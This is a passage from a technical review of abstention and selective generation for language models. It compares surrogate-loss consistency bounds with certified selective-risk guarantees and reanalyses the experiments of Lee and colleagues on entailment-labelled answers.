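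where $q$ is the classifier's predicted probability. At the minimum, $q$ is proportional to the true probability for each real class and to $1-c$ for abstaining. Abstaining therefore comes out on top exactly when no class has a probability above $1-c$, which is Chow's rule again.

Mao and colleagues prove that, when the minimizability gaps are zero, the excess rejection loss is at most $\sqrt{2(2-c)}$ times the square root of this surrogate's excess loss. If mean absolute error replaces cross-entropy, the bound becomes $n+1$ times the surrogate's excess loss, where $n$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $c=0.05$, these bounds guarantee an excess rejection loss of at most 0.01 when the surrogate's excess loss is at most about 0.00003 for cross-entropy or 0.0009 for mean absolute error.

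The extra class doesn't help with free text, where every possible answer would be its own class and many would be right. But another of their findings supports holding the predictor fixed. On three image datasets, training the predictor first and the abstention rule second consistently gave better results than training both at once with the cross-entropy surrogates.

### Passing the question on

Instead of abstaining, a system can pass a question to a person or a larger model. Researchers call this learning to defer, and they call the person or model an expert. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant penalty for deferring.

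Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove bounds for choosing between two options whose costs can depend on the question and its label. Their theorem also covers the selector for text, with "return" and "withhold" as the options. Using the cost-sensitive form of the rejection loss and a hinge, the surrogate is

$$\begin{cases}(1-c)\max(0,\,1+r(x)) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ c\,\max(0,\,1-r(x)) & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

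Among all functions, the excess rejection loss is then at most the excess surrogate loss. Because this bound has no square root, a surrogate excess of 0.01 is enough to guarantee a rejection excess of 0.01, where a square-root bound would require about 0.00003. Mohri and colleagues had objected to cost-sensitive surrogates partly because these surrogates lacked such bounds. The cost-sensitive method in their image tests used cross-entropy, so those tests provide little evidence about the hinge version.

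Even smooth surrogates can improve on the square-root bound if few questions are close calls. Bartlett and Wegkamp had used such a condition to show that their classifier learns faster when probabilities are rarely near $c$ or $1-c$. Mao and colleagues extend the idea to deferral, assuming that the class contains a best possible rule. The exponent in their bound rises from 1/2 towards 1 as close calls become rarer. In the example with every answer at 94%, by contrast, every question is a close call.

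Their work also covers realizable $\mathcal H$-consistency, which requires that if some rule in $\mathcal H$ has zero loss, minimising the surrogate within $\mathcal H$ also gives a rule with zero loss. Bayes-consistency doesn't imply this property. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound doesn't imply it either, because the surrogate's minimizability gap can stay above zero.

This property hardly matters for abstention with a fixed language model. Every abstention adds to the loss, so the loss can be zero only if the model is never wrong. The property matters more for deferral, where the loss can be zero if, for each question, at least one expert is right and the rule can learn which one to ask.

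With more than two experts, Mao and colleagues prove realizable consistency for a fixed predictor only under the assumption that at most one expert is right on any question. This assumption is very restrictive, because capable models often all get an easy question right. The $\mathcal H$-consistency bound for this case needs the same assumption when an expert's cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

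In their experiments with three experts and four sets of images, the new loss raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over an earlier one that lacked realizable consistency. When they trained the predictor and the deferral rule together, the new loss gained 0.2 to 0.5 points over the better of two earlier losses, but the systems split the images between the predictor and the experts very differently. On photographs of house numbers, the predictor kept 27% of the images under the new loss, compared with 65% and 79% under the earlier ones.

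## Why a consistent surrogate does not guarantee the target error rate

A user who wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong wants to limit selective risk, but the theorem of Mohri and colleagues concerns excess loss. In their survey of earlier work, Lee and colleagues note that the guarantee covers the consistency of a surrogate loss, not the selective risk. They aim to certify the selective risk itself.

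To get from the theorem to the user's limit, three things would have to be true:

1. Training brings the surrogate loss close to its minimum.
2. The rejection loss is then close to its minimum too.
3. The selective risk is then at most $\alpha$.

The middle claim follows from the theorem, at least when training ranges over all functions. Nobody can check the claim about training, and the claim about selective risk is false in general.

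### The minimum is unknown

Labelled data can estimate the average surrogate loss, but the minimum depends on each answer's true chance of being right, which nobody knows.

Suppose 90% of the answers are right in each of two populations. In the uniform population, every answer has a 90% chance of being right. In the mixed population, 90% of the answers are certainly right, 10% are certainly wrong, and a good selector could tell them apart. With $c=0.05$ and $A=2$, the lowest possible surrogate loss is 0.652 in the uniform population and 0.630 in the mixed one. A selector that gives every answer the same score, chosen to minimize the loss, has a loss of 0.652 in both populations and withholds everything. That is the right decision in the uniform population, but in the mixed one it needlessly withholds the 90% of answers that are right. Someone who saw only the loss of 0.652 couldn't tell whether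 the selector was right to withhold everything.

The average loss is also hard to measure precisely. When scores are near zero, the surrogate loss is about 0.42 for a right answer and 2.77 for a wrong one. If 11% of the answers are wrong, an average over 500 held-out answers has a standard error of about 0.03. The square-root bound becomes useful at a scale of about 0.00003, and reducing the standard error to that level would take about 600 million labelled answers. Even then, the minimum average loss would still be unknown.

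Measuring the rejection loss directly leaves the same problem. The coverage and error rate that Mohri and colleagues report for their selector with $c=0.05$ give a rejection loss of about 0.051. The lowest possible loss is at most 0.05, the loss from withholding everything, and at least 0.0055, the loss from withholding exactly the 11% of rewrites that are wrong. The selector's excess loss could therefore be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.045.

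### When training cannot choose every rule

When training searches a limited class of rules, the *H*-consistency bounds include minimizability gaps, which Mohri and colleagues say "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize".

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2026) shows how a consistent surrogate can pick the wrong classifier when only some classifiers are allowed. In its smallest example, the input is 0, 1 or 2, and the best classifier predicts "positive" for 0 and 2 and "negative" for 1. If the prediction may not switch from "positive" to "negative" as the input rises, the best allowed classifier predicts "positive" only for 2. Minimising the hinge loss finds this classifier, but minimising the exponential loss gives one that predicts "positive" for all three inputs, even though both losses are consistent when every classifier is allowed.

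The constraint forces the classifier to make some mistakes, so the surrogate has to rank those mistakes correctly. It is guaranteed to do so only if its penalty for a wrong decision is proportional to the true loss from that decision. Kitagawa and colleagues show that hinge losses have this property and that the exponential, logistic and quadratic losses don't. Even the hinge loss can fail if the constraint also limits the shape of the scores, for example to a straight line.

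They extend the result to weighted classification. When the predictor is fixed, minimising the rejection loss is a weighted classification problem. The exponential surrogate for rejection doesn't quite have the form they study, because its second term applies to both right and wrong answers. But it has the same weakness, as this invented example with $c=0.2$ shows.

| Model's confidence | Share of questions | Wrong answers | Best decision |
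|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 28% | withhold |
| Medium | 10% | 0% | return |
| Low | 40% | 90% | withhold |

Suppose a company requires that the system never withhold an answer while returning one it is less confident in. The selector can then return nothing, the high group, the high and medium groups, or everything. The rejection losses of these options are, in order, 0.20, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.50, so the selector should return nothing.

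With $A=2$ and the matching $B$, minimizing the surrogate loss gives a selector that returns the high and medium groups. If the scores can otherwise take any value, the lowest loss with this choice is 0.0019 above the unconstrained minimum, compared with 0.0034 for returning nothing. The selective risk is then $14/60$, or 23%, so even perfect training gives a selector whose error rate is above $c$.

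This happens because the surrogate's penalty for a wrong decision grows roughly with the square of the distance from the cutoff. The high group is 8 percentage points on the wrong side of the cutoff, so returning it adds little to the surrogate loss, even though it contains half of all questions. The medium group is 20 points on the right side, so withholding it adds much more per question. The weighted hinge from the previous section would correctly return nothing.

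### From excess loss to selective risk

Suppose someone did know that the excess rejection loss was small. Write $\Delta$ for this excess, $\phi$ for the coverage and $R$ for the selective risk. The selector returns a share $\phi$ of the answers and pays $c$ for each of the rest, so its rejection loss is

$$L = \phi R + c\,(1-\phi).$$

Withholding everything has a loss of $c$, so the lowest possible loss is at most $c$, and $L \le c + \Delta$. Putting the two together gives

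$$R \le c + \frac{\Delta}{\phi}.$$

The bound also holds when $\Delta$ is measured within a restricted class, as long as the class includes a rule that withholds everything.

Dividing by the coverage can make a small excess very large. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the selective risk can exceed $c$ by about 1.1 percentage points at 90% coverage, 10 points at 10% coverage, and 100 points at 1% coverage. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the same division in its analysis of thresholds. If an average loss exceeds its limit by $\beta$, the paper's bound on the error rate among returned answers rises by $\beta$ divided by the share of answers returned.

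No better bound is possible from $c$, $\Delta$ and $\phi$ alone. Suppose $c = 0.05$, the model is always wrong on 1% of questions, and it has a 10% chance of error on the rest. Every answer is too risky, so the best selector withholds them all, with a loss of 0.05. Now consider a selector that returns only the 1% that are always wrong. Its loss is

$$0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 0.0595.$$

The excess is only 0.0095, but the selective risk is 100%. The surrogate loss can also be close to its minimum. With $A=2$, it is only about 0.002 above the minimum if the selector scores those answers just above zero and all the others ideally.

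The share of questions that the model always answers wrongly could also be 0.1% or 0.01%. As this share shrinks, the excess surrogate loss and the excess rejection loss approach zero, as consistency requires, but every answer the system returns is still wrong. A model that confidently repeats a few popular misconceptions could produce such a group of questions.

The counterexample relies on a population in which the best selector returns nothing. If the best selector does return some answers, let $G$ be the amount by which its loss is below $c$. Then the selective risk is exactly

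$$R = c - \frac{G-\Delta}{\phi},$$

so it is at most $c$ if and only if $\Delta \le G$. With $c=\alpha$, unlimited data and no restriction on the rules, consistency would therefore eventually bring the selective risk below the target whenever $G$ is positive.

Nobody knows when this has happened, because neither $G$ nor $\Delta$ can be observed. $G$ can also be tiny. If the chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $G = c^2/2$, which is 0.00125 at $c = 0.05$. With $A=2$, the square-root bound guarantees an excess rejection loss that small only if the surrogate loss is within about 0.0000004 of its minimum.

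### The level of the loss can be checked

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) starts from the error limit instead. It uses the loss

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong and returned}] - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{returned}] + \alpha,$$

which is the rejection loss with $c=\alpha$. If the system returns any answers, its selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average of this loss is at most $\alpha$. The minimum doesn't come into it. For risk control, what matters is how large the loss is, and labelled answers can estimate that.

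The surrogate is never below the rejection loss, so a surrogate loss of at most $\alpha$ would be enough to guarantee the target error rate. But at the settings Mohri and colleagues used, $A = 4$ and $c = 0.05$, the surrogate loss is at least 0.168 even if every answer is certain to be right, so training can't bring it low enough to show that the selective risk is below 5%.

### The penalty is not the error rate

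Even a perfect selector's selective risk doesn't equal $c$. Suppose again that the answers' chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With $c = 0.10$, the best selector returns only the answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. These are 10% of all answers, and their chances of error are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, so the selective risk is 5%. With $c = 0.20$, it returns 20% of all answers, and the selective risk is 10%.

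A user who wants at most 10% errors and sets $c=0.10$ would therefore get half the coverage that the limit allows. Setting $c$ equal to the target keeps a perfect selector within the error limit but can reduce coverage more than necessary. An imperfect selector can exceed the limit even at this setting.

The value of $c$ fixes only the cutoff for a single answer. It does not set precision, the share of returned answers that are right, although Mohri and colleagues describe models trained with their loss as "directly optimized for a specific precision".

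The table compares their results on the sentence rewrites, except for two where they moved the threshold away from zero. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the four splits, and the last column is calculated from the error rate and coverage.

| Penalty $c$ | Measured error | Coverage | Rejection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.3% ± 0.5 | 92.1% | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 6.2% ± 0.3 | 91.2% | 0.065 |
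| 0.07 | 5.5% ± 0.5 | 90.6% | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 5.1% ± 0.1 | 88.1% | 0.051 |
| 0.04 | 4.7% ± 0.9 | 86.3% | 0.046 |
| 0.03 | 3.1% ± 0.9 | 62.1% | 0.031 |
| 0.02 | 1.7% ± 0.6 | 44.8% | 0.019 |

The error rate falls unevenly as the penalty $c$ is reduced. Cutting $c$ from 0.15 to 0.10 barely changed anything, while cutting it from 0.04 to 0.03 lowered coverage by 24 percentage points.

At $c = 0.05$, 0.04 and 0.03, the measured error rate is above $c$ by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points. The rejection loss is then also above $c$, so by that measure these selectors did marginally worse than withholding every rewrite. The differences are all within the reported spread, so the table doesn't show whether the true error rates are above or below the penalties. At $c = 0.05$, there were about 90 errors among 1,760 returned rewrites, and chance alone could move that rate by about a percentage point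 in either direction.

### Tuning the penalty

An obvious reply is that nobody has to set $c$ equal to $\alpha$. One can train with several penalties and keep the one that gives the desired error rate. The shared form of the optimal selectors supports this. For an error limit, Franc and colleagues give the cutoff on the chance of error as

$$\alpha + b, \qquad b \ge 0.$$

The number $b$ is the extra risk per answer that the easy questions can offset. With the evenly spread chances above, $b = \alpha$, so a user with a 10% limit should choose $c = 0.20$.

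But calculating $b$ requires knowing the distribution of the questions and their chances of error. In practice, people would have to choose $c$ by measuring error rates on labelled answers. Choosing a penalty this way needs the same correction for repeated attempts as choosing a threshold from data. With a Bonferroni correction for seven penalties, a selector with no observed errors needs 97 returned answers, instead of 59, to certify an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence.

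For some risk limits, no value of the penalty gives the best selector. In the first section's example with easy, middling and hard questions, any penalty below 0.10 gives a selective risk of 2%, and any penalty between 0.10 and 0.30 gives 5%. A user with a 4% limit would have to accept 2% risk with 50% coverage, or return a randomly chosen subset of the middling answers.

### Putting the limit into training

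Another approach is to make the error limit part of the training problem. Kalan and colleagues do this by putting a separate cap on a surrogate for each of two classes' errors. Each surrogate is never below the true error, so capping it also caps the true error. The caps therefore limit the level of each error, not just its excess over the lowest achievable error.

The guarantee allows some slack, because the caps apply to averages over the training data. The slack shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in a class, but it can be large. In one test on simulated telescope data, the smaller class had about 4,700 training examples and the cap was 5%. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a slack of more than 4.5 percentage points, before adding a term for the complexity of the network. The smallest test had roughly 70 healthy patients in its training data, and for them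 the same part of the formula gives more than 37 points.

The measured results were much better than these bounds. In the telescope test, the method kept both average errors just below 5% while abstaining on 43% of cases, compared with 60% for an older method. On other data sets, some averages exceeded the cap, the highest being 6.6% for a network that classified brain recordings.

These caps limit the share of each true class that the classifier gets wrong, counting abstentions in the total, so they don't limit selective risk either. In the telescope test, between 4% and 5% of each class fell outside its own region, but the classifier answered only 57% of the time, so up to 8% of its answers could have been wrong. Kalan and colleagues also leave it to future work to show that nearly minimizing the surrogate for abstention nearly minimizes the actual abstention rate.

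### Train first, then certify

Mohri and colleagues don't claim to guarantee a target error rate. They write that Geifman and El-Yaniv had already studied how to fit a threshold to a target precision, and that they used a simpler procedure for the methods that needed a threshold because this was "not our focus". They were interested in the quality of the scores. That suggests a division of labour in which the surrogate produces the scores and a separate calibration set certifies the error rate:

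1. Choose the correctness relation, the target risk and the confidence level.
2. Train selectors with the surrogate loss, perhaps with several penalties, and use separate labelled answers to tune the settings.
3. Freeze the selectors and fix the order in which to test them, from strict to permissive.
4. Label a fresh calibration set and certify each selector in turn with the exact binomial bound, stopping at the first failure.
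5. Deploy the last selector that passed.

The calibration answers must be ones the selector was not trained on, because a selector can memorise its training labels. If it memorised all of them, it would make no mistakes on the training data, and the binomial bound computed on that data would wrongly certify it for almost any target error rate.

Suppose the four strictest selectors in the table above were frozen, and new labelled rewrites gave the same coverage and error rates that Mohri and colleagues measured. The table shows the resulting 95% upper bounds on the selective risk.

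| Penalty $c$ | Coverage | Measured error | Bound from 500 rewrites | Bound from 2,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44.8% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.03 | 62.1% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.04 | 86.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 6.1% |

For a limit of 5%, 500 new labels would be enough to certify only the selector with $c=0.02$, which has 45% coverage. With 2,000 labels, the selector with $c=0.03$ would also pass, raising coverage to 62%. Measured error alone would favor $c=0.04$, with 86% coverage, but neither calibration set is large enough to certify that selector. Requiring certification therefore lowers coverage considerably here, though more labels would reduce the loss.

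One can also train a single selector and certify a threshold on its score, with zero as just one candidate. The condition that links $A$ and $B$ then matters less. With $c=0.05$, $A=2$ and the inconsistent choice $B=1$, the ideal selector withholds everything at a threshold of zero. But its scores still rise with the chance that the answer is right, so calibration data can find a good threshold. A threshold of about $-1.14$ gives the same decisions as the consistent version.

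As with any confidence score, poor training lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The advantage of Mohri and colleagues' loss over cross-entropy would therefore raise coverage, if it carried over to new data.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also separate these jobs. They use one part of the data to propose thresholds, another to certify a safe starting point, and a third to choose the final threshold. How far they can move from the starting point depends on its margin, which is its coverage multiplied by the difference between the target and its selective risk. With a 5% target, a threshold with 2% coverage and 1% selective risk has a margin of 0.0008, while one with 90% coverage and 4% selective risk has a margin of 0.009. When $c=\alpha$, this is the same quantity as $G-\Delta$ above. On three question-answering data sets, the method could return more answers than the starting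 point, but it was conservative when margins were small.

A certificate for selective risk doesn't include one for coverage, the probability of accepting an input. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats coverage as a separate quantity to certify, and notes that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method doesn't certify everything jointly. In the example with 2,000 rewrites, the selector with $c=0.03$ returned 62% of them, and a separate 95% lower bound on its coverage is about 60%. The risk and coverage bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

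## Selective generation with entailment labels

Certifying an error limit for free text requires answers that someone has labelled right or wrong, and these labels are expensive. In 2024, Lee and colleagues published two algorithms for certifying such a limit. The supervised one uses only human labels, while the semi-supervised one also uses labels from an entailment classifier and is designed to bound the effect of the classifier's mistakes.

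### The supervised method

The supervised method is Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search, with human entailment labels deciding which answers count as errors.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Lee and colleagues put 80% of their 4,595 labelled answers in the calibration set, which gives 3,676. The search takes 12 steps, so each bound uses $\delta/12$. (The printed algorithm counts errors among all labelled answers. The bound makes sense only for errors among the accepted ones, so this is probably a misprint.)

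### Adding labels from a classifier

In the semi-supervised method, an "unlabelled" answer still comes with a question and a reference answer, and lacks only the human verdict. Questions with reference answers are easy to find, so Lee and colleagues could add 10,000 unlabelled answers for GPT-3.5-Turbo and up to 27,000 for Alpaca-7B.

For a given selector, the method works as follows.

1. Take the human-labelled answers that the selector returns, and give each one the entailment classifier's score, $1-P(\text{contradiction})$.
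2. Find the lowest cutoff on this score that keeps false entailments below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, according to an exact binomial bound. A false entailment is a wrong answer that reaches the cutoff.
3. Label the unlabelled answers that the selector returns. An answer that reaches the cutoff counts as right, and any other answer counts as wrong.
4. Combine the counts into an upper bound on the selective risk.

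Labels made this way are called pseudo-labels. Lee and colleagues call the set of all answers that would pass the cutoff for a given reference an entailment set. They learn this set with conformal prediction, a family of methods for choosing sets of outputs with a bounded error rate.

The search for a cutoff doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the cutoffs it tries, because the number of returned answers stays fixed and raising the cutoff can only remove false entailments.

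### The decomposition

Here are 1,000 invented answers that a selector returned, with a verdict from a person and from the classifier.

| | Classifier: right | Classifier: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: right | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Human: wrong | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The true error rate is 15%, but the classifier's labels give 16%. Lemma 1 corrects the classifier's figure by adding the 20 wrong answers that the classifier passed (false entailments) and subtracting the 30 right answers that it failed (false non-entailments), which gives $2\% - 3\% + 16\% = 15\%$.

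On unlabelled answers, only the share that the classifier marks wrong is visible. Lemma 2 therefore takes the corrections from the human-labelled answers and replaces each term with a safe bound:

$$\text{selective risk} \le \varepsilon - L(\text{false non-entailments}) + U(\text{pseudo-labelled wrong}).$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper binomial bounds. The false non-entailments need a lower bound because the formula subtracts them, and overestimating them would make the risk look too small.

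Suppose the table shows the human-labelled answers, and the selector also returns 10,000 unlabelled ones, of which the classifier marks 1,600 as wrong. With 95% confidence overall, shared equally among the three bounds, the result is

$$3.2\% - 2.0\% + 16.8\% = 18.0\%.$$

The ordinary bound from the 1,000 human labels alone is 17.0%, so adding 10,000 answers made the bound worse. The extra answers reduce the uncertainty in the last term, but the two corrections still depend on the 1,000 human labels, and each adds its own margin of error.

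A more accurate classifier needs smaller corrections and margins. If it made only 5 mistakes of each kind in the 1,000 answers, and marked 15% of the unlabelled answers wrong, the bound would be 16.9%. So with these numbers, even a classifier that agrees with people 99% of the time barely improves on the human labels.

A stricter limit $\varepsilon$ reduces false entailments but makes the classifier reject more right answers. Lee and colleagues try five values of $\varepsilon$ and keep the lowest resulting bound. This bound fails with probability at most $\delta_E+\delta_S$, where $\delta_E$ and $\delta_S$ are the allowances for the corrections and for the pseudo-labelled errors. They prove this by adding up the failure probabilities for the five values, each at most $(\delta_E+\delta_S)/5$, but in Lemma 3 they mistakenly give $(\delta_E+\delta_S)/5$ as the total. The mistake doesn't affect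 the algorithm, which divides the allowances by five at the start.

The proof of Lemma 2 has a more serious gap. It applies the binomial bound for false non-entailments as if the cutoff had been fixed beforehand, but the method chooses the cutoff using the same human-labelled answers. Choosing the cutoff on one part of these answers and counting the false non-entailments on another would fix this, but leave fewer labels for each step.

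### Combining human labels and pseudo-labels

The algorithm now has two upper bounds on the error rate. One, $U_{\text{human}}$, comes directly from the human labels, and the other, $U_{\text{pseudo}}$, comes from Lemma 2. It combines them as

$$\hat U = w_{\text{human}}\,U_{\text{human}} + w_{\text{pseudo}}\,U_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where the weights are upper bounds on the shares of returned answers with and without human labels.

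Lee and colleagues assume that chance alone decides which answers get a human label. As they note, answers with and without a label then have the same true error rate, so either bound limits the selective risk by itself. Using the smaller bound would be as valid as combining the two and at least as tight, because the weights add up to at least 1 and the combination can therefore never be lower than the smaller bound.

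The corrections also depend on this assumption. For example, if a company had people label only the easiest answers, the classifier's mistakes on those might be a poor guide to its mistakes on the rest.

### Choosing between two scores

Since no one confidence score is best for every set of questions, the semi-supervised method considers three types of selector:

- return an answer if its probability reaches a threshold;
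- return it if its agreement with other samples reaches a threshold;
- return it only if both scores reach their thresholds.

With thresholds of 0.6 for probability and 0.8 for agreement, the third type would withhold an answer that scored 0.9 for probability and 0.5 for agreement. These functions are called "neuro-selection functions". The general definition allows a learned combination of many features, but the algorithms learn only the thresholds. Lee and colleagues leave the rest for future work.

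A selector with one threshold needs one binary search. When both scores must pass their thresholds, the algorithm runs a full search over the agreement threshold at every step of the search over the probability threshold. It then compares the best selector of each type. If several meet the target, it returns the one with the highest bound $\hat U$, because a bound close to the target suggests that the selector uses most of the error allowance.

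However, the selector with the highest bound doesn't always have the highest coverage. The algorithm could instead choose the passing selector with the highest coverage, because coverage on the calibration questions can be computed without labels and the proof is meant to hold for every selector tried.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The theorem for the semi-supervised method is

$$P_{\text{calibration set}}\Bigl(P(\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{answer returned}) \le \hat U\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

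The bound in this statement is $\hat U$, which the algorithm reports with the selector, not the user's target $\alpha$. If some selector passes, $\hat U$ is normally at or just below $\alpha$. If none passes, the algorithm returns the selector with the lowest bound, and $\hat U$ is above $\alpha$. A user who asks for 25% might therefore get a selector with a guarantee of 31%. Lee and colleagues call this property "controllable" because it is weaker than a promise to meet any target.

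The search can also end on a threshold that narrowly fails after an earlier one has passed. The printed algorithm still labels this a success, so the user should check $\hat U$ itself.

The confidence level has to cover every selector tried. The main experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo sets $\delta$ to 0.02 and uses 2,757 human-labelled and 10,000 unlabelled calibration answers, so each binary search takes 14 steps. The algorithm gives each type of selector a third of $\delta$ and divides that third among the thresholds.

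| Selector | Thresholds or pairs tried | Share of δ for each |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 14 | 0.00048 |
| Sample agreement | 14 | 0.00048 |
| Both | 14 × 14 = 196 | 0.000034 |

Almost half of each share goes to the two corrections, almost half to the human-label bound and the pseudo-labelled errors, and a tiny amount to the weights. Some of these amounts are then split among the five values of $\varepsilon$. The printed algorithm halves some of them one more time than the proof requires, so it uses only about five eighths of the permitted 2%.

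Dividing $\delta$ in this way has a moderate effect on the bound. With 2,000 accepted answers and an observed error rate of 22%, the margin is about 3 percentage points with the supervised method's share of $\delta$, and about 4 in the human-label bound for a selector that uses both scores.

The proof also has the same gap as Geifman and El-Yaniv's, because it counts only the thresholds that the search visits.

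### The experiments

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, both now long out of date. They asked each model to answer in a full sentence and converted the reference answers into sentences too. The target error rate was 25%, with 98% confidence. The semi-supervised method used 75% of the human labels in the calibration set, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers.

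For this method, the paper reports an error rate of 0.159 at a coverage of 0.733 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 0.069 at a coverage of 0.317 with Alpaca-7B. These error rates don't appear to be selective risks, so although both look far below the target, they may not be directly comparable to it.

The paper's tables seem to report wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. The GPT-3.5-Turbo test set contains 919 answers, of which the supervised method with sample agreement returned 790, with a reported error rate of 0.2209. That rate matches 203 errors out of 919 but no whole number of errors out of 790, since 174 would give 0.2203 and 175 would give 0.2215. Every other error rate the paper reports for this model on Natural Questions also matches a whole number of errors out of 919.

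Dividing by coverage gives the selective risk. For the semi-supervised method, this is 21.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo (146 errors in 674 returned answers) and 21.6% with Alpaca-7B (101 in 468). The table gives the recalculated figures for the main comparisons.

| Method and score | GPT-3.5-Turbo: coverage | Selective risk | Alpaca-7B: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, chooses the score | 73.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 21.6% |
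| Semi-supervised, agreement only | 77.7% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 21.8% |
| Supervised, answer probability | 64.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| Supervised, agreement | 86.0% | 25.7% | 41.5% | 23.7% |
| Uncertified heuristic, answer probability | 17.2% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 20.4% |
| Uncertified heuristic, agreement | 81.8% | 24.5% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| Exact match, answer probability | 55.0% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
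| Exact match, agreement | 53.3% | 17.1% | 25.6% | 21.4% |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the supervised method's error rate is slightly above the 25% target for both scores. Chance could easily produce a rate of 25.7% among 790 answers if the true rate were just under 25%, so this doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment on 100 random splits of the data. Their plots show error rates below 25% for the methods that certified a selector every time. If the plots, like the tables, divide errors by all questions, they are a weak test. At 73% coverage, the selective risk would have to reach 34% before the plotted error rate reached 25%. The splits also reuse the same 4,595 answers, so they can't measure how the methods would do on fresh data.

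### Did the extra answers help?

Lee and colleagues present the semi-supervised method as a way to use fewer labels. Its coverage was 73.3%, compared with 75.4% for the supervised method, which used all the labels. With Alpaca-7B, the semi-supervised method had higher coverage, at 31.7% compared with 29.6%.

However, the supervised figures are averages over the two scores. With sample agreement as the score, the supervised method reached 86.0% and 41.5% on the two models, well above the semi-supervised method in both cases. The supervised method had a third more human labels, which accounts for some of the difference.

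A user might not know in advance that agreement was the better score. On questions from SQuAD, with a limit of 15%, the supervised method reached 89.6% coverage with answer probability and only 31.9% with agreement. The semi-supervised method, which chooses the score automatically, reached 85.0%. Automatic choice is useful here, but it doesn't require pseudo-labels. The supervised search could run once for each score, using half of $\delta$ each time, and the user could keep whichever passing selector had the higher coverage. That would widen the margins only slightly.

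Another result in the paper suggests that pseudo-labelling itself can reduce coverage. Lee and colleagues ran a single-score version of their semi-supervised method with all the human labels and listed it among the fully supervised methods. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and sample agreement, it had 54.1% coverage, compared with 86.0% for the plain supervised method. We would expect this from the worked example when the corrections are uncertain.

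With the semi-supervised method, average coverage over ten splits rose when Lee and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled answers from 1,000 to 10,000 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 10,000 to 25,000 for Alpaca-7B. But these experiments don't show that pseudo-labels give more coverage than the plain supervised bound, which is the relevant baseline if the aim is to get the most coverage from a given set of human labels.

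### Exact match and the uncertified heuristics

The exact-match selectors for GPT-3.5-Turbo had selective risks of 24.4% and 17.1% according to the human labels. These risks met the target on the test answers, but the method could not certify any of the selectors using exact-match labels.

The heuristics use the entailment classifier with a fixed cutoff and treat its labels like human labels. The version in the table also discards answers the classifier is unsure about. With sample agreement, it reached 81.8% coverage on GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 8 percentage points more than the certified semi-supervised method, and stayed under the target error rate.

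The heuristic looks preferable on this result alone, but its coverage was 17.2% with answer probability, and on SQuAD it was 2.3% with answer probability and 10.3% with agreement. Its labels were apparently too strict there. On other data they could be too lenient, and the selector would then exceed the target error rate without warning. Discarding the unsure cases is also risky, because they may be wrong more often than the rest.

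The semi-supervised method can't always certify a selector either. It met the 25% target on only 18 of the 100 splits when it had to use answer probability alone, but on all 100 when it could choose among the three types of selector.

### How much slack is left

Lee and colleagues list the gap between the target and measured error rates as a limitation, especially for Alpaca-7B, and suggest that a tighter bound may be needed. Most of the gap seems to arise because the measured rate is a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer. Alpaca-7B's reported rate is as low as 6.9% largely because the system answered less than a third of the questions. As a share of returned answers, its error rate is 21.6%, almost the same as for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

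The remaining gap of 3 to 4 points is about what we would expect from the sample size. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the semi-supervised method had roughly 2,000 human-labelled answers above its threshold. With an error rate of 21.7% and the small share of $\delta$ available, the bound from human labels alone would be around 25%. More labels or fewer candidate selectors would reduce the gap.

The same correction probably applies to the SQuAD results. It would raise the reported error rate of the semi-supervised method with sample agreement from 1.7% to 7.8%. That is still well below the 15% limit, so the bound does seem to have been loose on SQuAD.

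The paper's other limitations are the cost of human labels and the assumption that calibration and future questions are drawn independently from the same population.

### Later work

Jeong and colleagues applied the approach to code, using generated unit tests instead of human verdicts. They describe their guarantee as a direct consequence of the work of Geifman and El-Yaniv and of Lee and colleagues, and it has the same form. The error rate is below the requested level if the method can reach it, and otherwise below the lowest level the method can certify.

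In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) treat each machine-made label as a hypothesis to test and accept only a subset, chosen to keep the rate of wrong labels in it below a limit. Lee and colleagues instead keep every pseudo-label and correct the total for the classifier's mistakes.

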